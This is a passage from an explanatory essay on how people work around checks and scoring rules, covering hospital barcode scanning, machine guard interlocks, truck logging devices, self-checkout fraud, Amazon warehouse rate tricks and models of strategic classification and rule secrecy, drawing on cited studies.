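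A nurse can scan a copy of a patient's barcode stuck to a door frame instead of the one on the patient. A worker can mute a safety device's alarm or disconnect its switch. A truck owner can avoid an electronic recorder by running an engine old enough to be legally exempt. None of these people has entered a false figure. The scanner did read the patient's barcode, and the record is misleading only because readers will assume that the barcode was on the patient.

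### How a barcode scan checks a drug

A nurse at the bedside is often the last person who can stop a medication error. Many hospitals therefore use barcodes to confirm that the right patient is getting the right drug, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the intended procedure:

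1. The nurse scans a staff badge to open the system.
2. The nurse collects the drugs from a supply area.
3. The nurse compares the labels with the patient's electronic medication record.
4. The nurse scans the barcode on each drug.
5. The nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. The nurse gives the drug.
7. The nurse records that the patient has had it.

If the drug does not match the order, or the wristband belongs to someone else, the computer sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and give a reason. The nurse can also override the scan, for example when a label is torn.

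The software only compares the code on a patient's wristband with the code on a tablet's packet. If a nurse separates either code from the patient or tablet it identifies, the software can report a match even when the wrong patient swallows the tablet.

### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs at two of them, interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, attended staff meetings and read a month of override logs from four. At the fifth, a team that included nurses, pharmacists and engineers listed 202 ways that giving drugs could go wrong, 92 of them related to the barcode system.

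The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the wristband. One changes the order of steps, with the nurse recording a drug as given before the patient has taken it. The other seven add a step or change how someone performs one. The researchers also found 31 probable causes, of which 12 lay in how the hospital organised the work, 11 in the technology, three in the task, three in the surroundings and two in the patient's condition or behaviour. Causes and workarounds did not match one to one. Giving a drug without scanning it, for example, had 19 possible causes.

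According to the override logs, which covered December 2005, nurses overrode the patient check on 4.2% of 142,203 occasions and the drug check for 10.3% of 307,698 administrations. A nurse who scans a spare barcode needs no override, and the log records an ordinary scan, so these figures don't measure how often nurses used workarounds, although they are sometimes read that way.

The logged reasons only partly explain the overrides. A missing or unreadable wristband accounted for 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides. For 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, the only reason given was that the barcode would not scan, which leaves open whether the fault was in the label, the scanner or the way the nurse held it.

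### Spare barcodes, repeated scans and muted alarms

Nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and attached them to door frames, supply cupboards, clipboards and scanners. Some wore several patients' barcodes on a belt ring or as bangles on a sleeve. A nurse could scan the copy and the drug together, get a match, and carry the drug to the patient. After the scan, the nurse had to rely on memory alone to give the drug to the right person.

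Several problems led to this workaround. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. The scanner was often attached to a computer on a cart, and some carts were too big for the patient's room or had to stay plugged into a socket in the corridor. Drugs that needed refrigeration were kept away from the cart and the bed. When a patient was in isolation for an infection, the scanner could carry the infection out of the room, and a plastic cover could stop it from scanning.

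Sometimes the equipment worked but there were too few nurses. Drug Topics' *Bar code shortcuts lead gaps patient safety* describes a hospital in the north-eastern United States where three night-shift nurses called in sick. The remaining staff made substitute barcodes for their patients and scanned them all before going into any of the rooms.

Another shortcut was to scan one packet several times. Suppose a patient needs 200 mg and the pharmacy sends four separately packed 50 mg tablets. The nurse is meant to scan all four packets, but scanning the first one four times produces the same record. If one of the other packets holds a different strength or a similar-looking drug, the scanner never reads its label. The pharmacy's stock was partly the cause, since a single 200 mg tablet would have needed only one scan. Some nurses thought supplying the exact dose was the pharmacy's job.

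Nurses also muted the alarms to avoid waking patients, or left the cart in the corridor and took the scanner to the bedside, where they could not see warnings on the cart's screen. They had some excuse, because scanners could beep for successful scans as well as failed ones. Staff therefore confused the two or stopped listening.

A few of the causes came from earlier attempts to make people comply. At some hospitals, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. After batteries failed, staff kept the equipment charging constantly, which wore the batteries out sooner, and one group of hospitals eventually replaced every battery. Koppel and colleagues concluded that none of the workarounds was malicious and that repeating the rules might not reduce them. But they also reported that, over a later year at the four East Coast hospitals, nurses apparently changed the drug or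 the patient after 23,828 alerts, so the check that nurses were bypassing was often useful.

### Whether workarounds go with errors

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could allow, but did not count errors or harm. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) counted errors in Dutch hospitals for *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. Nurses used a workaround in 66% of the 5,793 administrations observed, which involved 1,230 patients. (*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a later analysis of the same data, gives 62.7%.) The odds of an error were 3.06 times as high with a workaround, which does not mean the risk was three times as high. If 10% of administrations without a workaround went wrong, for example, the ratio would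 imply errors in about 25% of those with one.

Workarounds and mistakes are strongly associated, but haste could cause both. In the later analysis, the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. as in the morning. If nurses are also more tired or busier in the evening, they might make more mistakes whether or not they scan. The researchers adjusted their estimate for other factors, but they could not adjust for any that the observers did not record.

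Omissions made up 78% of the errors, unordered drugs 8% and wrong doses 6%. A barcode on a door frame could send a drug to the wrong patient, but it is harder to see how it could result in a patient getting no drug at all. The Dutch figures are good evidence that administrations are riskier when staff use workarounds, but they don't measure how many errors proper scanning would have prevented.

Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital. The nurses did not scan 29% of the drugs or 20% of the wristbands. Most of the unscanned drugs (196 of 259) had no barcode, and nurses scanned 91% of the drugs that had one. But nurses labelled many of the drugs themselves, and some saved old labels to avoid printing new ones, so some of the missing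 barcodes resulted from a shortcut another nurse had taken earlier in the day.

For 11 of the 213 patients, the scan stopped a nurse from giving a drug that a colleague had put in the drawer by mistake. Mulac and colleagues measured departures from hospital policy, not their effect on patients. Departures may also be more common than they recorded, since some nurses said they were scanning only because somebody was watching.

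Electronic records avoid that problem. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) used the records of 613,868 drug administrations on five wards of a London hospital trust, from April 2019 to July 2020. The share of drugs that nurses scanned ranged from 5.6% to 67% across the wards, and the share of patients from 4.6% to 89%. Scanning declined on four of the wards, and nurses on the busiest, an acute medical ward, nearly stopped scanning.

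On the fifth ward, drug scanning rose from under 20% to over 55%. A senior nurse there ran a campaign that publicly recognised the colleagues who scanned most, and senior nurses discussed the problems with the system and tried to fix them. The ward had the same software as the others, so the equipment alone cannot explain why people stopped scanning elsewhere. However, the campaign was not randomly assigned, and the pandemic disrupted all five wards in the last months of the study.

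The reasons nurses gave for not scanning are less reliable than they appear. On four wards the most common reason was "barcode unreadable", which was also the first choice on the drop-down menu. Observers saw nurses in busy areas dismiss the request to scan without trying. In one month on the four wards that scanned more, nurses changed what they were doing after 37% of 586 mismatch alerts, including 93 of the 114 alerts about the wrong wristband. Many of the others were false alarms, such as an alert about two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose.

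Scanning probably reduces errors somewhat even when staff use it imperfectly. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, researchers observed nurses on six wards of a Dutch university hospital before and after it introduced scanning together with machine-packed single doses. The share of administrations with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%. The study had no comparison group, and the packaging may explain part of the drop.

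### Guards on machines

Dangerous factory machines often have a guard with an interlock, a switch that prevents the machine from running while the guard is open. The switch usually senses a metal tongue or magnet attached to the guard, so a worker can run the machine with the guard open by putting a spare tongue or magnet in the switch. Other workers bridge the switch with a wire or remove the guard.

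Germany's accident insurers, who pay for workplace injuries, investigated the bypassing of machine guards in HVBG's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). Accident studies had suggested that workers often disabled guards, but there was no reliable estimate of how often. The insurers surveyed safety experts with one general questionnaire and one more specialised one. According to a press release from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, around 1,000 experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had a guard bypassed, permanently or temporarily. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports the figure as 37% of protective devices, which is a different quantity because one machine can have several. Both versions rest on the experts' estimates, not on a count of machines in factories.

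Workers bypassed guards to make the job simpler or faster. According to KANBrief, machines often had no safe way to do certain jobs, especially setting up, adjusting and finding faults. The problem was widespread on recent machines as well as old ones. *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* describes similar complaints from operators of computer-controlled cutting machines. They accepted that interlocks were necessary, but said some guards blocked their view or made it impossible to machine unusually shaped parts. Some thought the manufacturer had fitted the guard to protect itself in court.

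The insurers' institute repeated the survey between 2019 and 2022 with about 840 safety specialists. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports their estimate that workers had tampered with more than a quarter of all machines, mostly with management's tolerance, and attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year to the tampering. The DGUV recruited these respondents at trade fairs, in journals and through social media, so they selected themselves, and people who care about tampering were probably more likely to answer. The difference from the earlier 37% therefore doesn't show that tampering declined.

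### How designers assess the incentive to defeat a guard

If workers bypass a machine guard because they cannot do their job with it closed, a stronger switch will either stop the job or lead them to find a more effective way to bypass it. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, designers therefore examine workers' motive for bypassing the guard as well as the switch itself.

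1. Choose a suitable interlock and mount it securely.
2. List what people will do with the machine over its life, such as production, setting up, changing tools, clearing jams, cleaning and fault-finding, and note which operating modes are available for each task.
3. For each task, check whether a worker can do it with the guard in use. Then consider what the worker would gain without the guard, such as a better view, a faster job or fewer interruptions.
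4. Where there is something to gain, change the design or add an operating mode so that the worker no longer needs to defeat the guard.
5. If an incentive remains, make defeat harder. The designer can hide the switch or put it out of reach, use fastenings that workers cannot easily undo, give each guard a coded tongue so that a spare from another machine won't work, or program the machine to check that the guard opens when it should.

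An annex to the standard contains a table for the second and third steps, and the DGUV institute offers a similar assessment matrix for free.

In a hypothetical example, coolant covers the window of a milling machine. During normal production, the operator loads a part, shuts the guard and waits. Leaving the guard open would save a few seconds per part. When setting up a new part, the operator has to see the tool approach the metal, but cannot with the guard shut. The designer would record a small incentive to bypass the guard during production and a very large one during set-up, which deserves attention first. A better window might be enough. Otherwise, the machine could have a set-up mode in which it moves slowly with the guard open, and only while the operator holds down a button.

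The table depends on the designer's knowledge of the work. A designer who has never cleared a jam on the machine may leave that task out, just as a programmer may not think of a basket with two items. The assessment also happens before the factory sets its production targets, which can give workers a strong incentive to tamper with the machine to save a few seconds per part. IBF Solutions, a firm that sells machine-safety software, points out that manufacturers have both a legal duty to prevent tampering and the means to do it. But manufacturers do not control the production targets or whether a supervisor ignores tampering.

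### Truck drivers and the older-engine exemption

US truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window that starts when they begin work. The limit is meant to keep exhausted drivers off the road. For decades, drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, the law has required most drivers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

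An electronic logging device needs data that many old engines cannot supply. The Federal Register's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) lists many exemption requests that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) considered when it wrote the rule, including requests to exempt vehicles from before model year 2000. The agency granted that exemption. Drivers of exempt trucks must still obey the hours limits, but they can keep paper logs.

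The model year of a truck is only a proxy for the electronics in its engine. Overdrive's *The cost of pre-2000 ELD regulatory indecision* describes an owner-driver named Carlson whose 2001 Freightliner had an older, fully mechanical Caterpillar engine. If the exemption depended on the truck's model year, Carlson would need an electronic logging device that could not get data from his engine. The exemption later came to depend on the engine, so it covered trucks like his and also much newer ones with old engines. An owner can buy a "glider kit", a new cab and frame without an engine, and install an old engine in it. Lockridge (2020), in *Running Pre-2000 Engines, Paper Logs Calls for Right Documentation*, advised drivers of such trucks to carry plenty of paperwork, because an exempt truck could still run into trouble at a roadside inspection.

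Whether this is gaming depends on the owner's reason. An owner who keeps an old engine because it is cheap to repair is using the exemption as the regulator intended, but one who installs an old engine to falsify a paper log is gaming it. A roadside inspector would see the same engine in both trucks. Carlson's case and Lockridge's advice show that such trucks exist, but not how many owners kept or fitted an old engine to escape the device.

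Land Line's *Where's the safety benefit?* (2023) reports that drivers of older trucks were still using paper logs, and that safety groups and the Truckload Carriers Association wanted the FMCSA to end the exemption that allowed this. Land Line's *TCA, safety groups push for ELD mandate on older trucks* reports that the FMCSA had already asked for comments on whether the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate should cover pre-2000 engines. Many drivers replied that the devices did not make anyone safer.

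### Crashes after the mandate

The drivers had some evidence on their side. The US Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. An earlier official test supported the forecast, finding that trucks with the devices had an 11.7% lower crash rate and a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations than trucks without them. But the data came from only 11 carriers and included a disproportionate share of large fleets, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Before the mandate, carriers could choose whether to install the devices, and those that did may already have been better run.

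The device improved compliance with the hours rule. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article in which researchers describe their analysis of FMCSA data, reports that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% once the agency enforced it strictly.

Although the violations fell, crashes rose among small carriers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Mandate FMCSA and the Law of Unintended Consequences* reports increases of 11.6% among independent owner-drivers and 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Unsafe-driving violations also rose, most among the small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before. The researchers used seven large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier as a control group. The mandate changed little for those seven, but a general change in traffic or weather should have affected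 their crashes too.

The researchers suggest that drivers sped up to fit their trips into the permitted hours. Suppose a driver starts at 6 a.m., drives to a nearby loading dock and waits there until 11. The permitted hours end at 8 p.m., which leaves nine hours for a 500-mile trip. At an average of 55 mph, the trip takes slightly too long. With a paper log, the driver could write that the day had started later. But the device has already recorded the drive to the dock, so the driver has to stop short of the destination or average at least 56 mph. Any further delay raises the speed required.

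This explanation fits the rise in unsafe driving, but the comparison is imperfect. An owner-driver and a carrier with thousands of trucks compete for different work, so a change in the freight market could have affected them differently. People in the debate often cite a cruder statistic, reported by FreightWaves, that the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks per 100 million truck miles rose by 5.4% between 2016 and 2020. That figure has no control group and includes the first year of the pandemic, so it is weak evidence of the devices' effect.

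### Faults in the equipment and the protection itself

When people get around a piece of equipment, the obstacle may be a fault that somebody could repair without weakening the check, or it may be the check itself, which protects people because it is inconvenient. The three cases include both kinds of obstacle.

| | Fault that a better design could remove | Inconvenience that protects someone |
|---|---|---|
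| Barcode scanning | Unreadable labels, dead batteries, carts too big for the room | Going to each patient with that patient's drugs |
| Machine guards | Blocked view, no safe mode for setting up | Keeping hands away while the machine runs at full speed |
| Logging devices | A device that an old engine cannot feed | Stopping when the hours run out |

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would still want the workaround if the equipment worked perfectly. A nurse who copies a barcode because the wristband is soaked wouldn't want the copy if the hospital supplied waterproof wristbands. The short-staffed night shift would still have wanted its substitute barcodes, because it lacked the time to walk from bed to bed. A hospital can address that shortage with more staff or fewer duties, but a better scanner would make little difference.

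People can also misjudge which kind of obstacle they face. A nurse who mutes a scanner's alarm at night sees the noise as a fault, while the hospital sees it as the warning. Both have a point, and a scanner that vibrated in the nurse's hand might satisfy them. Some checks even save work, so staff have little reason to get around them. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time when it replaced a second check by a colleague.

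The driving limit that blocks the truck driver is mostly a protection. The device measures driving time accurately, and the limit is meant for drivers who want to keep going. But the warehouse was at fault for the hours the driver lost at the loading dock, and it did not have to log anything. Extending the exemption would let the driver falsify the log again, and ending it would not shorten the wait.

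## What customers and monitored workers do when they know the rule

Shoppers, loan applicants, truck drivers and warehouse workers deal with systems that assess them, while a nurse who scans a spare barcode is handling someone else's case. These customers and workers have more to gain personally than a clerk does. They usually cannot edit the file, but they can change what they declare, when they act, or how they do the work that the system measures.

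### Cherries sold as carrots

A self-checkout relies on the customer for some of its inputs. Loose fruit often has no barcode, so the customer weighs it and picks its name from a menu, and the till charges the price of whatever the customer picked. Taylor (2016), in *Supermarket Self-Checkouts and Retail Theft*, describes an Australian supermarket chain that discovered in 2012 that it had recorded selling more carrots than it had in stock. In one week, more than 1,000 self-checkout transactions had each included more than three 1 kg bags. An English supermarket found one shopper who had scanned 18 bags of carrots and apparently nothing else. A purchase that large could be genuine, but genuine purchases could not explain the Australian chain selling more carrots than it had. Customers were passing off cherries, grapes and other expensive goods as carrots.

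This is fraud by the test applied to the dented refrigerator, because the entry is false and the customer gains at the shop's expense. Many people who do it call it "cheating" instead of stealing, largely because they have paid something, according to Taylor. Nobody would excuse the similar method described in *UPC Switching Scam* (Schneier, 2008). A man printed false barcode labels at home, and he and others stuck them on vacuum cleaners, generators and other goods, bought the goods at the lower prices and sold them on eBay. He admitted conspiring to steal more than $1 million in merchandise in a year.

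Surveys give very rough figures for how many customers steal at self-checkouts. Two British money-saving websites reported 19% and 30%, but Taylor warns that they ran the surveys for publicity and did not publish their methods. A later American survey by LendingTree, reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-checkout a Failed Experiment*, found 15%. Another 21% had taken an item by accident, and most of them did not correct the mistake.

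Transaction data suggest that choosing the wrong item is a small part of the losses. In 2026 the University of Leicester published a study of 39 retailers, led by the criminologist Matt Hopkins and commissioned by the industry group ECR Retail Loss. Customers picked the wrong item in 0.18% to 0.2% of transactions, at an average cost of €1.50, and failed to scan something in 1% to 4.8%, at an average cost of €2.50. At these rates, wrong items would cost a shop about €30 per 10,000 transactions, and missed scans between €250 and €1,200.

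Neither figure separates theft from error. The retailers' estimates of the share of losses due to theft ran from 6% to 80%, which suggests that they do not know the share. When the till displayed a message telling customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% corrected the entry. Many had probably made a mistake, although a thief who sees that message also has a good reason to correct the entry.

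Spot checks may miss most scanning errors. ECR Retail Loss's *Self-Checkout in Retail* examined shops where customers scan goods as they walk round. It found an error in 2.88% of partial audits, in which staff rescan only some of the items, but in 43.4% of baskets that staff rescanned completely. If staff chose suspicious baskets for the full check, that would explain part of the difference.

### Splitting, timing and asking for a person

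Other tactics involve no false entry, or only a trivial one. Suppose a till allows two discounted bags of rice per sale, and a customer who wants four buys them in two sales. If the shop set the limit to share out scarce stock, the customer has taken rice meant for someone else. If the shop only wanted to stop traders buying in bulk, a customer who is also shopping for a neighbour has done no harm.

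Or suppose a company has charged a caller twice, and its telephone menu has no option for that. The caller says "cancel my contract" because the company sends those calls to a person. The statement is false, but it gets the caller to someone who may be able to decide the case, which the menu should have done anyway. If the menu does cover the problem and the caller says the same thing to avoid the queue, the caller gets through sooner by making everyone else wait longer. These examples are invented. Such tactics leave little trace, because the till records two ordinary sales and the telephone system records a customer who wanted to cancel.

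Timing is easier to document in lending. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans routinely try to raise their credit scores artificially, for instance by opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period. The new credit lines are real, so the system receives accurate data. Opening them can win approval both for borrowers who will repay and for borrowers the lender should have refused because they will default.

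### Tricks in the Amazon warehouses

Monitored workers face a rule like this all day. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) studies workers at Amazon's American warehouses, which the company calls fulfilment centres. Over two years from September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities that workers ran, collected the most-discussed posts, and interviewed 16 workers, none of them managers, from 16 warehouses in 12 states. The interviews averaged 81 minutes. Cheon could not observe the warehouses, and partnering with Amazon to get access would have limited what she could report.

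Every product, shelf and employee badge has a barcode. Scanners record each task, and software calculates a "rate", the number of tasks a worker completes per hour. According to workers' posts, the standard for a newly hired picker, who fetches goods from the shelves, was over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak seasons. A gap of more than a few minutes between scans counts as "time off task", which the worker has to explain to a manager. One interviewee said more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

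The rate is a poor measure of effort. If a conveyor stops, the worker's rate falls. A 15-minute break also counts against the rate, so workers hurry afterwards to make up for it. One worker complained that the system gave no extra credit for large, awkward items. The tricks exploit the same difference between the scans recorded and the work done.

| Trick | What the worker does | Likely effect on others |
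|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | Logs out for five minutes so that the system reassigns a spread-out route | A colleague gets the slow route |
| Virtual picking | Prints the barcodes of shelves and items and scans them all in one place | A scan no longer confirms that anyone was at the shelf |
| Repeated scanning | Scans one book and its shelf ten times, then shelves ten identical books together | None if the count is right |
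| Picking and choosing | Collects many small items first to leave time for bulky ones | Little, if the bulky items still get picked |
| Stretching a break | Leaves an item one scan short of completion until the break ends | Amazon pays for slightly more rest |
| Covering for a neighbour | Scans an item at an absent colleague's station | The system misses the absence |

The last column is inferred from how each trick works, because Cheon and Erickson did not measure the effects. Virtual picking resembles the nurses' use of copied wristbands, and repeated scanning resembles scanning one tablet packet four times, though miscounting books is less dangerous than giving a patient the wrong tablet.

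To interpret the tricks, Cheon and Erickson use the sociologist Michael Burawoy's idea of "work games". Burawoy worked in a factory where employees tried to beat their production quotas. He found the contest so absorbing that he worked harder than anybody had asked him to, and he argued that people who play a game accept its rules by playing. Cheon and Erickson distinguish three kinds of response:

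- **Active consenting-resistance.** The worker accepts the target but resists the software's instructions for reaching it. Most of the tricks belong here, including virtual picking.
- **Passive consenting-resistance.** The worker breaks a workplace rule unnoticed, for example by sitting on a case of water for a quick rest, while keeping up the rate.
- **Non-consenting resistance.** The worker avoids the game altogether, for example by hiding in the toilets or faking a phone's location to clock in from elsewhere.

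The distinction explains why someone may work hard to deceive a system even though they have accepted its target. Cheon and Erickson add that most of the tricks suit management because they keep productivity rates high. That is doubtful, because the rate is only an indirect measure of how many goods the warehouse moves. A worker who cherry-picks raises their own rate by leaving the slow route to someone else, and the warehouse ships no more than before.

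Some tricks plausibly correct an unfair figure, such as scanning quickly to make up for a conveyor fault. The official remedy is to ask a manager to clear the record, but some workers said this went better for people on good terms with their manager. The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Cheon recruited from forums where workers exchange such tips, and the researchers expected some workers had kept their best tricks to themselves.

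### A model of people who respond to a cut-off

The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people adapt to a rule like this. It begins with the finding that pupils whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The model is a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may spend effort or money to change the input. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original input. Because it publishes the rule first, it must predict how the Contestant will respond. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses this formulation.

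In a simple version, a lender accepts anyone with a score of at least *t*. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs *k* in money or trouble. An applicant who starts at *x* must pay *k*(*t* − *x*) to reach the cut-off, and does so if the cost is no more than the gain:

*t* − *x* ≤ 1/*k*

If *k* is 0.1, applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points. With a cut-off of 60, someone at 55 will give up 0.5 to gain 1, but someone at 45 won't try because they would have to give up 1.5 for the same gain.

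Suppose there are 300 applicants, ten at each score from 50 to 79, and only those who start at 60 or above are qualified. If nobody manipulated their score, a cut-off of 60 would accept every qualified applicant and no one else. If everyone responds as the model predicts, all 100 applicants in the fifties raise their scores to 60 and are accepted too. The lender can keep them out by raising the cut-off.

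| Cut-off | Unqualified people accepted | Total cost to unqualified applicants | Total cost to qualified applicants | Average cost per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 0.075 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0.275 |

With a cutoff of 70, the lender accepts exactly the 200 qualified applicants, because nobody scoring in the fifties can afford to raise their score that far. But the 100 qualified applicants scoring in the sixties now have to inflate their scores to get loans they already deserved, and those who refuse or don't know how get no loan. Total spending on manipulation is still 55, and the qualified applicants pay all of it.

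Milli and colleagues use "social burden" to mean the average money or effort that qualified people must spend to meet the cut-off. They proved that if a higher score always takes more to reach, any cut-off more accurate than the original also increases this burden. They criticised earlier work, including Hardt and colleagues', for considering only the decision-maker's accuracy, and suggested that the best cut-off will often lie between the two extremes.

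The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose each added point costs one group of applicants 0.2 because its members have less money or worse advice. They will raise their scores by only five points, so with a cut-off of 70 the lender rejects everyone in the group who starts between 60 and 64, although all of them are qualified. Milli and colleagues illustrated such differences with data on FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores.

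Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to respond as precisely as the model assumes. Hardt and colleagues tested their own method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, allowing for errors in the assumed costs. It classified reviews better than a standard method even when there was only a little gaming, but the test did not measure the burden on honest reviewers. Supermarkets face a similar trade-off. Weighing surfaces and exit gates deter thieves but slow down every customer, as The Economist's *The parable of the supermarket self-checkout* (2026) points out.

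### When the score was wrong to begin with

So far the example has assumed that the original score is always right, so the lender makes a mistake whenever it approves someone who raised their score from the fifties. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) uses a more realistic model in which each person has an observable score and a hidden qualification, such as whether they would repay a loan. The two are related, but some people with low scores are qualified.

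In the example with the cut-off of 60, suppose 30 of the 100 applicants who score in the fifties would repay. If all 100 manipulate their scores to reach 60, the lender corrects 30 wrong refusals but makes 70 wrong loans, a net increase of 40 errors. If 70 of them would repay, the same manipulation removes 40 errors. Manipulation makes the decisions more accurate whenever more than half of the people who reach the cut-off this way are qualified.

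Manipulation should rarely improve accuracy for a lender with a well-placed cut-off. If the lender has set the cut-off at the score where applicants become more likely than not to repay, most applicants below it will not repay, so accuracy falls if they all raise their scores above it. Manipulation can still help if the score underrates a particular group, or if qualified people are more likely to manipulate it than unqualified ones. In Georgia, the households that responded to the benefit threshold were somewhat poorer than the rest, and so in greater need of the benefit. By contrast, at the bank whose officers ran repeated scoring trials, the loans with the most trials defaulted more often.

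Counting errors equally can also mislead. Suppose a lender earns £100 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £900 on a default. It needs nine good loans to cover each bad one, so it gains from manipulation only if more than 90% of the applicants who move above the cut-off will repay. The bank's repeatedly retried loans at the cut-off of 14 fell just short of that, at about 88% after a year. With these invented amounts, 100 such loans would lose £2,000, even though most of the borrowers deserved their loans.

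### Whether to keep the rule secret

All this seems to support keeping the rule secret. If applicants don't know which inputs count, they can't change the right ones, so the lender can leave its cut-off at 60. In the first version of the example, nobody would pay anything and every decision would be correct, a better result than any published cut-off gives. Colombia's experience after officials learned the poverty formula is evidence that disclosure can do real damage.

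Rules are hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from the system's decisions. Amazon did not tell all its workers how it tracked them, so workers asked one another online. Cheon and Erickson conclude that opacity did not stop workers from trying to find out.

A rule that applicants only partly know may also be worse than a published one. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, model applicants who have to estimate the rule from the data they can get. In the lending example, suppose the lender has secretly raised its cut-off to 70, but applicants believe it is 65. Those who start between 60 and 64 raise their scores just to 65, and those between 65 and 69 think they already meet the cut-off. The lender refuses all 100 of them, though all are qualified.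 If it had published the new cut-off, they would all have reached 70.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that disclosure sometimes leads to gaming, but argue that decision-makers invoke the danger far too readily. In their view, disclosing something about a rule seriously increases the risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

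1. The proxies are imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change in ways that improve their chances.
3. Changing them is worth the cost.
4. The change improves the proxy without improving the person's true eligibility or reflecting it more accurately.

Unread books meet all four conditions. An applicant's age fails the second, and paying off a debt fails the fourth because it makes the borrower a better risk. New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random lottery numbers, and officials have defended keeping the process secret partly by saying that parents would game it. But parents cannot change a random number, so explaining how the numbers work would not help anyone cheat. The carrot trick also meets all four conditions, but secrecy cannot prevent it because customers have to see the menu.

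The fourth condition also distinguishes gaming from what Cofone and Strandburg call strategic error correction, in which a person uses knowledge of a rule to avoid an unjustified refusal. For example, a couple who learned that a lender's form counted their shared debt twice could enter it only once. Keeping the rule secret would prevent this correction as well as gaming.

These conditions are useful but harder to apply than they look. An applicant and a lender may disagree about "true eligibility", and the lender adopted the score because it could not observe eligibility directly. Cofone and Strandburg also concentrate on what the people being judged can change, but in Colombia officials could easily alter a household's recorded schooling, though the household could not change its real schooling. Anyone applying the second and third conditions should therefore ask what every person who handles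 the data can change.

Cofone and Strandburg mainly object that decision-makers have their own reasons for secrecy. They regard public agencies, and many companies, as agents meant to serve the public who may use secrecy to hide bias or careless design. They would therefore not let decision-makers choose what to keep secret. An auditor could see details that applicants cannot, while the public could see how often the system makes each kind of error for each group. Large differences in error rates between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could try to rebut.

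Publishing error rates doesn't help anyone inflate a score, so the argument that disclosure encourages gaming hardly applies to them. But error rates are difficult to calculate, because a lender can count the borrowers who defaulted but doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

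## Whether people who depart from the rule do better than the rule

When staff override a system, their organisation sees how the override turned out but not what the system's own decision would have led to, just as a lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Some retailers have dealt with this by blocking a random share of their employees' overrides and comparing the results. To interpret those results, it helps to know how often a person has to be right for overrides to do better than the system.

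### The break-even point

Suppose a departure from the rule is right with probability *p*. When it is right, it gains an amount *g* compared with following the rule, and when it is wrong, it loses *l*. On average it pays if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). For the lender that stood to gain £100 or lose £900 on each loan, this gives the earlier figure of 90%.

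The manager of the appliance shop can be wrong more often without losing money overall. Suppose he uses his override key to sell a dented £400 refrigerator for £300. If nobody would have paid £360, the till's minimum, the shop would have had to send the refrigerator to a clearance dealer for £150, so the override gains £150. If somebody would have paid £400 the next day, the override loses £100. The manager therefore breaks even if he is right in 100/250, or 40%, of such cases.

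Suppose the shop sells 1,000 refrigerators a year, and 50 of them have a dent bad enough to justify a bigger discount than the till allows. The till's limit is right for the other 950, or 95%. The manager uses the key to override the limit 60 times and is right 45 times, or 75%. On those 60 refrigerators, the limit would have been right only 15 times, so an owner who took the key away because 75% is lower than 95% would lose money. Each correct override earns the shop £150 and each wrong one loses £100, so the manager's overrides earned 45 × £150 − 15 × £100 = £5,250. If the manager had cut the price of 60 refrigerators at random, about three would have been badly dented, and the shop would have lost £5,250.

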